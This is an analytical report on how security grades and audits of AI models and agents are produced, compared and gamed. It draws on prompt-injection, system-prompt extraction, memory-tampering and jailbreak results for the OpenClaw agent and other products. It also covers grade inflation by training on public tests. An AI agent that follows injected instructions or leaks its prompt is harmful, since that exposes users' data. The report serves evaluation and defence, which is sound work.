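|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 | How the scorer reads the answer | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | How the scorer reads the answer | 85.9% | 59.2% |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Limit on the length of a reply | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| CTI-Bench (one task), Gemma-4 | Whether unreadable answers count | 100% | 0.2% |

In the first two rows, the first score comes from searching the model's written reply for its answer, and the second comes from checking which of the listed answers the model gives the highest probability. Qwen3.6 leads Gemma-4 by 40 points with the first method and trails it by 27 with the second. Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method better in general.

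The other two rows are closer to plain faults. SecEval's harness limited replies to five tokens (fragments of words), but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so every request failed. The 0.3% came from answer letters that the scorer happened to find in the error messages. In the CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so leaving out the unreadable answers produced a perfect score.

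Berriche and colleagues then built a harness that standardises nine settings and retested all ten models. Nine of them moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, meaning that models ranked higher before tended to rank lower in the retest.

MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, so changes in rank could easily be due to chance. To test this, the researchers drew 5,000 random samples of the questions, keeping each model's old and new results on a question together. Across the eight benchmarks, every change of three or more places went in the same direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

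These benchmarks test what a model knows about security, so the effects may not be the same size in attack audits, where a judge seldom has to extract an answer letter from a reply. But audits also limit reply length and have rules for unreadable output. Mistakes in these settings would tend to make the product look safer than it is, because a reply cut off after five tokens rarely looks like a successful attack.

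Berriche and colleagues say that several choices in their standardised harness have defensible alternatives. Anyone comparing two published scores has trouble finding out which choices produced them. Of 72 settings, nine for each of the eight benchmarks, the researchers could not reproduce 44 from the documentation alone.

Tests with the same label can produce different results. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test how well models score the severity of software flaws, but they rank the ten models very differently. The agreement between the two rankings is 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two audits that each report a result for "prompt injection" could disagree just as much.

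### Which build did the auditor test?

Users of OpenClaw, one of the two agents scored in the IETF draft, choose which language model it uses. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran the same 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six models. They then repeated the tests with an added approval layer, which checks each action before the agent takes it and pauses risky ones until a person agrees.

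| Model | Attacks blocked without the layer | Attacks blocked with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

A score for "OpenClaw" that doesn't name the model is therefore almost meaningless. On these attacks, the choice of model matters far more than the approval layer. The layer's gains may also be overstated, since Shan and colleagues leave tests with real human operators to future work, and the last column probably assumes a person who refuses everything the layer flags.

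The choice of model made much less difference in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026). Prompt injection compromised the agent in 31% of runs with DeepSeek-R1, 35% with Llama-4-Maverick and 37% with GPT-5.2. Shan and colleagues tested none of these three models, so the narrower spread could come from the models or the attacks. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* also reports failures in 7% to 10% of runs without injection and attributes them to ordinary errors. An audit without those control runs could have counted these failures as successful attacks.

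The software around the model also affects audit results. KimiClaw is a cloud service that Moonshot AI built on OpenClaw. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 attacks on each product with the same model, Kimi K2.5. By the published counts, 50 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and 84 against KimiClaw, which gives pass rates of 75.6% and 59.0%.

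KimiClaw did worse than OpenClaw on some types of attack, but not all. Attacks that spread from one computer to others succeeded against KimiClaw eight times out of 12, compared with once against OpenClaw. But all 15 attempts to smuggle data out failed against KimiClaw, while three succeeded against OpenClaw. Wang, Gao and colleagues think the framework is the most likely explanation for the differences, because KimiClaw is more permissive and better at carrying out long sequences of steps.

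The interface an auditor uses to reach the agent can also change the result. KimiClaw's web page blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, such as the path to a system's password file. Typing attacks into that page would test this filter along with the agent, but another interface might bypass the filter.

One way to make ratings consistent is to rate every product as its vendor ships it, as Adversa AI does for AIRQ. Protections that a customer has to switch on appear in an agent's profile but don't raise its score. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks* gives OpenClaw one defence point out of 15, partly because the sandbox that would isolate the commands it runs is off by default.

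A company that turns on the sandbox is no longer running the configuration that was rated. If the change added two defence points and affected nothing else, AIRQ's formula would raise OpenClaw's score from 4.24 to 5.91. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that builds of the same platform can score points apart, with a wider spread than entire classes of agents. The AIRQ report recommends scoring each platform twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer configures it. The default score is fairer for comparing vendors, while the configured score describes what the customer will run.

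### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed suite sends the same attacks to every product. An adaptive attacker, such as PRISM Eval's software, changes each attempt in response to the product and usually succeeds more often. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) argues that good results on fixed benchmarks can therefore give a false sense of security. Zou's organisation runs a public platform for adaptive testing, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the reasoning doesn't depend on Zou's affiliation.

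F5 publishes a separate index for each kind of test. Its index for models is the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), which F5 describes as a score for resistance to prompt injection and jailbreaks. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.03 on CASI.

The Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) covers whole systems. In its tests, autonomous attacking programs learn from failed attempts, spread an attack over several messages, and target hidden prompts and document stores. The score depends on how sophisticated the attacker has to be, how long the system resists, and whether it reveals useful clues even when it blocks an attack.

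F5 says that Alibaba's Qwen3 scored competitively on CASI but failed to withstand the more persistent attacks in agentic testing. This is a vendor's claim, given without scores for either result, but it is plausible because a model that refuses an obvious attack may give in to a persistent one. However, CASI and the agentic index, ARS, use different tests and formulas as well as different attackers, so the gap between 80 on CASI and 50 on ARS isn't a 30-point drop on any common scale.

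Audits can also assume attackers with different levels of initial access. *Your Agent, Their Asset* reports results for 12 attack scenarios on a live OpenClaw agent with four models. The average attack success rate was 24.6%, but for the same agent it rose to 64–74% when the attacker had first tampered with one part of what the agent stores (its capabilities, identity or knowledge). Which figure is relevant to a company depends on whether an outsider could get at the agent's stored files.

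Adaptive attackers don't always succeed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw agent and make it leak a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts worked. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short instruction never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. It isn't clear how much the instruction helped, because there was no second challenge without it.

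This result is compatible with the 83% for the same model in Shan and colleagues' tests. In some of their attack scenarios, the user directly asked the agent for something it shouldn't do, but the emailers were strangers who could only plant text for the agent to read. Claude also refused in the one planted-text scenario that Shan and colleagues describe in detail.

### Why OpenClaw has both a B and a 2 out of 100

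SpiderRating's *OpenClaw 2026.3.1 Security Evaluation* gives OpenClaw a B, with 7.3 out of 10. The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* reports that the agent scored 2 out of 100 when the developer Lucas Valbuena tested it with the ZeroLeaks tool. Adversa AI rates it 4.24, and the IETF draft by Han and colleagues gives it 15.53 out of 100.

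SpiderRating and ZeroLeaks measured almost entirely different things. SpiderRating's composite score for OpenClaw had three parts. A scan of the source code for flaws earned 10.0 out of 10 and counted for 35%. The written descriptions of OpenClaw's tools earned 3.0 for quality and counted for another 35%. The project's health, including its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, earned 9.2 and counted for the remaining 30%. SpiderRating's evaluation describes no attacks on a running agent.

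ZeroLeaks tried to extract the agent's hidden instructions and to inject new ones. With Gemini 3 Pro, 84% of the extraction attempts and 91% of the injections succeeded. OpenClaw also scored only 4 with Codex 5.1 Max, but 39 with Claude Opus 4.5. Well-written code does little to stop someone from persuading the model to misuse it, so the B and the 2 could both be accurate. The two results don't meet the first of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions because they estimate different quantities.

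SpiderRating's first automated scan reported 18 flaws and gave OpenClaw an F. Human reviewers judged all 18 to be false alarms, many because the scanner had mistaken a harmless text-search function for a dangerous command of the same name. SpiderRating then gave OpenClaw's code a perfect score, which may be too generous. Adversa AI lists a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 that let attackers run forbidden commands, and says that OpenClaw's developers fixed it in version 2026.3.11. SpiderRating examined version 2026.3.1, released days earlier, which probably still contained the flaw.

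Adversa AI's rating of OpenClaw cites a test result without its configuration. The profile gives OpenClaw no points for filtering its input, citing Shan and colleagues as having found a defence rate of only 17%. That figure is the result for DeepSeek V3.2, the weakest of the six models. It is also the average across models for sandbox escape attempts, which is based on only three scenarios. With Claude Opus 4.6, the same agent blocked 83% of all attacks.

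The profile's label is also unreliable. The profile calls the score of 4.24 "High" in one place and puts it in the "critical band" in another. Under the published AIRQ bands, the score would be "Medium Risk".

The two academic tests look more comparable because both tested OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, but the agent blocked 27.7% of Shan and colleagues' attacks and 75.6% of those from Wang, Gao and colleagues. The 95% Wilson intervals, about 17% to 42% and 69% to 81%, are too far apart for chance to explain the gap.

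A different mix of attack categories can't easily explain the difference either. In the larger suite, only one of 13 categories, reconnaissance, had a success rate above the 72% that Shan and colleagues found overall, so reweighting the categories would produce 72% only if most of the weight went to reconnaissance. Shan and colleagues' individual attacks must have been harder to resist, or their rules for counting a success looser.

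Some of Shan and colleagues' scenarios fit that explanation. In one, the attacker asks the agent to read a system log outside its working folder, and most of the models didn't recognise the request as malicious. In others, the testers give the agent an innocent task and check whether it does more than the task needs. Each scenario also ran for up to three turns, so an agent that refused at first could still comply later. The published results don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

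### Running the same tests on both products

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by running the same attacks on both products with the same harness, judge and number of attempts. Wang, Gao and colleagues did this for OpenClaw and KimiClaw, so the 17-point gap they found is much better evidence than any comparison between the grades above.

The suite must not consist of attacks developed by breaking one of the two products. Zou reports that 15% to 50% of successful attacks transfer to other models. A suite built from attacks that broke product X might therefore succeed nearly every time against X and only a third of the time against Y, even if Y were just as easy to break with attacks designed for it.

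Adaptive attackers will send different messages to different products, because each attack depends on how the product responds. The auditor can still give each product the same attackers, goals, starting access and budget.

When both products face the same cases, the auditor should compare the results case by case. This is called paired analysis. Let *b* be the number of cases that only the first product failed, *c* the number that only the second failed, and *n* the total. Then

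difference in pass rates = (*c* − *b*)/*n*

standard error ≈ √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*

The example agent failed eight of its 200 cases, for a pass rate of 96%. A rival product that failed 16 of the same 200 cases would have a pass rate of 92%. If the auditor treats the two results as separate samples, the four-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

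If seven of the example agent's eight failures were also among the rival's 16, *b* would be 1 and *c* would be 9, and the margin would shrink to about 3.1 points. If the two products were equally secure, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But if the products had no failures in common, *b* would be 8 and *c* would be 16, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The pass rates are 96% and 92% either way, so a buyer who sees only those can't tell whether the difference is convincing.

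### Linking different suites with anchor tests

Two auditors with different suites can still include a common set of cases in both. Exam boards use such anchor questions to compare papers from different years. Here is an invented example:

| Product | Suite | Score on its own suite | Score on the anchor tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Y | 2 | 80% | 90% |

X has the better headline score, but Y did better on the only tests run on both products. The most likely explanation is that suite 2 is harder.

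The item response model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used gives an estimate of X's pass rate on suite 2. If every case within a set is equally difficult and has a discrimination of 1, then ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is a product's pass rate, equals the product's ability minus the difficulty of the tests. For Y, this value is 2.20 on the anchor tests and 1.39 on suite 2, so suite 2 is harder than the anchors by 0.81. X's value on the anchors is 1.39, so its value on suite 2 should be about 0.58, which is a pass rate of 64%, compared with Y's 80%.

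The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of anchors and the attacks they cover. With 50 anchors, the ten-point gap between X and Y has a margin of error of about 14 points, although pairing the results might reduce that. With 400, the margin is about five points. The calculation also assumes that a single ability explains how a product handles every kind of attack, which was not true of the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied. The anchors should cover the same mix of attacks as the full suites to limit the resulting error.

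### Keeping old attacks or adding new ones

Comparing results over time requires a suite that doesn't change, and every score should be printed with the version numbers of the suite and the scoring formula. When Adversa AI rescaled AIRQ's attack-surface score, the minimum for agents with the lethal trifecta dropped from 6.0 to 4.8, though the agents were no safer.

A frozen suite goes stale, however, because developers learn to block the attacks in it. According to F5, researchers found a way to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026. Anthropic suspended the model and retrained its safety classifier, and the technique then failed more than 99% of the time. A suite that contained this technique would show a large and real improvement, but the improvement might not extend to the next jailbreak. Audits from before and after the fix also describe two different systems under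 the same name.

F5 (2026) announced leaderboards that it updates every month, and F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* says that the attack library behind them gains more than 10,000 prompts a month. This makes each month's scores more relevant to current attacks but harder to compare with earlier ones. F5 reports that xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 70.28 on CASI and Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, and presents this as a decline in security between versions. That may be right, but F5 doesn't say whether both models faced the same prompts.

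An issuer can update its suite and still compare scores over time by running both the old and new suites on the same products whenever it makes a change. Suppose a product withstands 95% of the old attacks and 85% of the new ones on the day of the switch, and its next version withstands 90% of the new ones. Someone who saw only the headline scores would think the product had fallen from 95% to 90%, but it improved from 85% to 90% on the new suite.

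The issuer could also keep a fixed core of attacks in every edition and report its score separately. Publishing the core lets developers train their products to pass it, but keeping it secret prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the attacks. A reasonable compromise is to publish each core when the issuer retires it. A buyer choosing a product today should give more weight to the score on fresh attacks, though the core score is a better guide to whether a product has improved since last year.

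## How grades are used and what a report must disclose

Few buyers can have an auditor run the same attacks on every product they are considering. Most must decide using a letter grade from one issuer and perhaps a different grade from another.

### The case for a single grade and the case against it

Supporters of a single grade argue that it helps buyers decide. *AILuminate* gives each chatbot one overall grade because people without technical training ask questions such as "Should I buy this system?", which need a yes or no answer. Rune Kvist, co-founder of AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, makes the same argument about large companies. According to TBPN Digest (2026), he says that risk managers at firms like JP Morgan face go-or-no-go decisions without the data to make them confidently. Someone has to turn hundreds of test results into a yes or a no, and a specialist will probably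 do it better than a buyer with no experience reading attack transcripts.

Another argument for grades is cost. ReversingLabs, a software security company, collected industry reactions to RiskRubric's letter grades. Erich Kron of KnowBe4 pointed out that testing many models is difficult and expensive, so a trusted outsider's results would help. Arnault Chazareix of GitGuardian asked whether the grades were better than what most people do now, "which is nothing", and answered "Probably". That is the right comparison, because choosing a model by a flawed grade can still be better than choosing the most popular one.

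Rosario Mastrogiacomo of Sphere Technology Solutions expects vendors to improve their security in response to public grades, much as they made models faster and cheaper in response to performance benchmarks. This is plausible, but developers have also learned to score well on benchmarks without making their models much better at anything else.

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which draws on interviews with dozens of people who attack language models, takes the opposing view that the goal of red teaming "isn't to quantify security". Red teamers look for behaviour that nobody has seen before, and a single success is enough to show that a failure is possible. NVIDIA still sees a use for fixed sets of attacks. Low marks on them show that a model has weaknesses, but full marks don't show that it is secure, because developers can patch a model against public prompts.

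The two sides disagree less than they seem to. NVIDIA also makes yes-or-no decisions, and postpones the release of a model that falls short of expectations. It publishes garak, which prints pass rates. It objects to treating a high number as proof of security. A buyer who accepts that objection can still use grades, treating a low one as a reason to reject a product or ask hard questions and a high one as a reason to look more closely.

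The OWASP AI Exchange takes a position between the two. It asks testers to report the steps that reproduce each finding and how often those steps work, instead of just a pass or fail. This keeps the numbers but ties each one to a specific weakness.

### Release gates, purchasing rules and insurance

Scores are most reliable when developers use them to compare versions of their own product. For example, Promptfoo's limit of 7.0 on the risk score works as a gate in the automated pipeline that builds and tests each new version. The suite, the harness and the judge can stay the same between versions, so a change in the score probably reflects a change in the product. The weakness is that the company that wants to release the product also chooses the tests and the severity ratings.

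Buyers can set minimums too. John Carberry of the security firm Xcape told ReversingLabs that a security team could refuse any model that scores "below a B on the security and privacy pillars". It matters that his rule names the pillars. Gal Moyal of Noma Security, a partner in RiskRubric, gives some of the scheme's weights as 25% for security, 20% for reliability and 20% for privacy. If the composite is a weighted average, a model with 20 out of 100 for security and full marks for everything else would score

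0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 100 = 80

which is a B on both of the alliance's draft scales. A purchasing rule that asked only for an overall B would let this model in, and Carberry's rule would keep it out.

Buyers can also use a grade to set the conditions of a purchase. Moyal suggests A-rated models for sensitive uses and C-rated models, with extra controls, for less risky ones. Reavis proposes closer monitoring for a model with a low transparency score and stricter input checks for one susceptible to injection. Setting conditions is more sensible than rejecting every product that misses a cut-off by a point, but buyers need the pillar scores and the evidence behind them, because they can't tell from an overall C which control to add.

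Carberry warns that a score is valid only for a moment, because developers keep updating their models. Moyal replies that RiskRubric rescans each new version and re-evaluates every model monthly. A purchase contract usually lasts longer than a month, so a buyer who relies on a minimum grade needs a clause covering a drop in the grade.

AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents, awards a certificate instead of a letter grade. According to TBPN Digest, the standard has 50 requirements, and AIUC attacks the agent, scores the company's compliance, and then passes or fails it. LRQA, an assurance firm that works with the scheme, says the testing involves thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. BSI, the British standards body, audits the company's policies and controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Companies that pass can show a trustmark on their entry in the Cloud Security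 Alliance's public registry of providers.

A pass-or-fail certificate avoids the false precision of distinguishing a B from a B+, and if a company has to meet every requirement, strength in one area can't make up for failure in another. But a certificate still depends on a cutoff, and it gives less information than a letter grade because a product that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily.

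Insurers see more than the public does, because AIUC uses its underlying score in the policies it designs with traditional insurance companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the price of a policy reflects how safe the system is, and that Kvist compares this to cheaper insurance for cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes. A customer about to connect the same agent to its own records could reasonably ask for the score too.

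### What Illinois and California ask auditors to report

Two new state laws regulate audits of AI, and neither asks the auditor for a grade.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the country. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

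The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The report must explain any material departure from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

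"Substantially complied" is close to a pass or fail, so the law doesn't entirely avoid an overall judgement. TechNet, an industry group, objected to this part of the bill. Its representative argues in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. The bill's sponsor in the House, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. His reply addresses whether auditors are competent, but two competent firms could still disagree about what counts as substantial compliance. Because the law also makes the auditor describe each material departure, readers can at least see the reasons for the verdict.

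California's law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry of auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from covered work. An auditor's report must include the scope, the results with enough documentation to show their basis, and suitable remedies for each deficiency. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gap in the available evidence or access. These are minimum requirements, so an auditor could add a letter grade, but it would have to appear in the same report as these limitations.

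According to CIO Dive, Governor Newsom signed a companion bill, SB 813, on the same day. It establishes how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

Most of the grades in earlier sections fall outside these rules. The Illinois audits check compliance with that state's law, and California's cover internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If a vendor commissions a red-team exercise and prints the resulting A in a brochure, the exercise is probably neither kind of audit. A buyer can still copy the two lists into a contract.

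### Do grades predict harm?

A grade is most useful to a buyer if products with better grades later suffer fewer or less serious attacks. The published methods described earlier show how issuers calculate grades, but include no data on how often A-rated and D-rated products were later breached.

*AILuminate* discloses a related gap. A questionnaire in its appendix lists ways a benchmark can fail and marks which remedies MLCommons adopted. MLCommons did not adopt the remedy of comparing the test prompts with prompts from a live system and publishing the differences, partly because privacy concerns make it almost impossible to record what unsuspecting users type. Without that comparison, nobody knows how closely the test resembles real use. Even one kind of test can be a poor guide to another. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that resistance to single messages doesn't predict how a system will hold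 up over a long conversation.

A direct study of whether grades predict incidents would need many products. Suppose 2% of A-rated products and 6% of D-rated ones have a serious incident each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need to follow about 370 products with each grade for a year and have reliable reports of their incidents. But companies often keep incidents private and change their products during the year.

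Buyers' choices would also distort the results. If buyers follow Moyal's advice and use A-rated models for the most sensitive work, those models will handle more valuable data and attract more skilled attackers. They could be breached more often than C-rated models even though they are harder to attack. A fair study would compare products used for similar work.

Company-wide cyber ratings are older than AI security grades. Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard rate a company's security largely from what they can observe over the internet. In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan reported a statistically significant correlation between Bitsight's ratings and cyber incidents. That correlation is useful to an insurer that covers thousands of companies, but it is a much weaker guide to any one of them. It also doesn't carry over to AI grades, which measure different things in different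 ways.

Those ratings caused disputes because they marked companies down based on data the companies considered wrong or incomplete. In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce published principles for fair and accurate security ratings, which rating firms and rated companies had developed together. Under these principles, rating firms should explain their methods, let companies challenge and correct ratings, validate their models, give notice of changes, and keep commercial relationships from affecting ratings. Mastrogiacomo expects vendors to dispute AI grades too once the grades become influential. An issuer should set up an appeals procedure before then and publish what each appeal changed.

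Insurance claims may eventually provide better evidence. If AIUC or its partners compare claims with the scores they used to set prices, they will learn whether low-scoring agents cost more to insure.

### Six ways to raise a grade without improving security

**An easier suite.** A company can raise its grade by choosing what the auditor tests. Without the prompt-injection category, the example agent's average would rise from 96 to 98. Leaving attacks out can be honest, since the OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to remove attacks whose harm the organisation would accept, and to keep them aside in case its circumstances change. But a buyer may not accept the same harms, so the report should name the suite and its version, give the number of cases in each category, and list the attacks the auditor removed and the threats nobody tested. The OWASP AI Exchange counts a gap in coverage as a finding.

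The size of a test suite can also mislead. An auditor who applies each of 20 jailbreaks to the same ten harmful requests has 200 cases but only ten different requests. *AILuminate*'s questionnaire calls this bulking, and one of its remedies is to state how many original prompts the cases came from.

A vendor can have a hardened build audited and sell a weaker one. For instance, it could switch on an approval layer for the audit, like the one Shan and colleagues tested, and ship the product with the layer off. MLCommons forbids this for advertised *AILuminate* results. The system prompt, model weights and safety features must match those in the test, and a vendor that adds a new system prompt must present the system as untested.

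The report has to describe the tested configuration precisely enough for a customer to check whether the product matches it. Vendors often want to keep the system prompt secret, but they can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone with the text can compute and that changes if the text does. A customer's auditor could then confirm under a confidentiality agreement that the product still uses that prompt.

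**Reclassified findings.** On a scale where one critical finding limits the grade to a C, rerating the example agent's leak from critical to high, or dismissing it as a false positive, would raise the grade to an A. Either change may be justified and should be allowed, but the report should print the original rating next to the final one, with the name of whoever changed it and the reason.

**Training on the tests.** Suppose half of a suite is public, and a developer trains its agent until it withstands every attack in that half. If the agent withstands 80% of the attacks it has never seen, its overall score is 90, which raises its grade from a B to an A on a scale where an A starts at 90. Carberry raised this risk about leaderboards. Moyal answered that RiskRubric generates thousands of prompts for each model, which makes memorising them harder, though a developer can still train against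 the same general techniques.

Keeping test prompts secret gives less protection than it seems to, because when a developer hosts its own model, every prompt passes through the developer's servers. *AILuminate*'s questionnaire lists this among its risks. MLCommons also prohibits adjusting a system to refuse all questions on the benchmark's topics, and even an accidental breach of its rules can lead to a permanent ban. The most useful disclosure is separate pass rates for attacks the developer could have seen before and for new attacks. A large gap suggests that the model was trained on the tests, or at least that the old attacks have become too easy.

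**Retesting until a pass.** As calculated earlier, a system that withstands 85% of attacks has a 22% chance of scoring at least 90% on 50 tests. If its vendor commissions five audits, each with a fresh set of 50 attacks, the chance of at least one such score is

1 − 0.78⁵ = 71%

and the vendor can publish that one. The report should list every audit of the product in the past year, including any that the vendor stopped early. A vendor that changes auditors could still hide the earlier results, so the stronger remedy is a public register in which auditors enter each audit before it begins. *AILuminate*'s questionnaire includes a strict limit on the number of evaluations among its possible remedies, but MLCommons did not adopt it for version 1.0.

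Retesting after a repair is good practice, and the OWASP AI Exchange recommends it. A report can show the results from before and after the repair and describe what the developer changed.

An auditor that also sells security products has a reason to grade harshly at first, so that the customer buys something, and generously afterwards, to show that the purchase worked. An auditor that sells only audits may still hope that the vendor will hire it again. The report should disclose who chose the auditor, who paid, whether the fee depended on the result, and what else the auditor sells to the same customer.

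Illinois and California go beyond disclosure and prohibit some conflicts of interest. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. In California, a registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any control it designed or operated for the customer. For example, it could not conduct a covered audit of a filter it had installed.

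AIUC combines several of these roles, since it wrote the standard, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and helps design the insurance that follows. Its incentives aren't all bad, because an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to look for them that an ordinary auditor lacks. That reason is stronger the more of each loss AIUC bears itself, so a buyer should also ask how much it bears.

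### A model report for the example audit

The example audit could disclose all of this in about two pages. The first part gives the results, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Category | Attacks withstood | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| Data leakage | 49 of 50 | 98% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| Tool misuse | 50 of 50 | 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
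| Harmful content | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| All | 192 of 200 | 96% | 92.3% to 98.0% |

The second part explains the grade and the conditions of the test. Its details are invented, like the audit itself.

| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Grade | C. The score of 96 falls in the A band, but an open critical finding limits the grade to C. |
| Grading rule | The four categories have equal weights. A starts at 90, B at 80 and C at 70. An open critical finding allows nothing above a C. |
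| Critical finding | A stranger's message made the agent email customer records to an outside address. The attack worked again in 6 of 20 repeat attempts. The company proposed a rating of high, and the auditor kept it at critical. |
| System | Model version, test date and hash of the system prompt. Email and refund tools on, no human approval, content filter on. The live product uses the same settings. |
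| Suite | Version 3.1, with 200 cases from 120 original attacks. The agent withstood 39 of 40 public cases and 153 of 160 new ones. |
| Attempts | One per case, each a single message. No errors or timeouts. |
| Tool check | The auditor first issued a genuine refund and sent a genuine email, to confirm that both tools worked. |
| Judge | A language model. A person confirmed all eight failures and read 100 of the 192 passes, chosen at random, without finding a missed attack. |
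| Not tested | Long conversations, instructions hidden in attachments, tampering with stored data, and commands sent straight to the refund system without going through the model. |
| Other audits | One in the past year, of the previous version. It scored 91 and received a C. |
| Interests | The company chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee. The auditor sells it nothing else. |
| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if the model, system prompt, tools or permissions change. |

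Several entries let a reader check the grade. Every category scored at least 90, so the composite would fall in the A band under any weights, and the C is due entirely to the critical finding. The reader can also use the entry on the judge to set a rough upper limit on how many successful attacks it missed. If five of the 192 passes were successful attacks, a random sample of 100 passes would have missed all five only about 2% of the time. Four is barely plausible, so the true pass rate on these cases could be as low as 94%.

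Repeat attempts matter more to a buyer than any of this. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who can send ten messages has about a 97% chance of getting customer records.

The full report should include the steps for reproducing that attack, but the public version should omit them until the company has fixed the flaw. NVIDIA recommends telling a model's owner first and allowing time for a repair. Illinois lets developers redact details that would endanger security, but requires them to describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. The same rule would work here if the public version keeps the finding, its severity and the attack's success rate.
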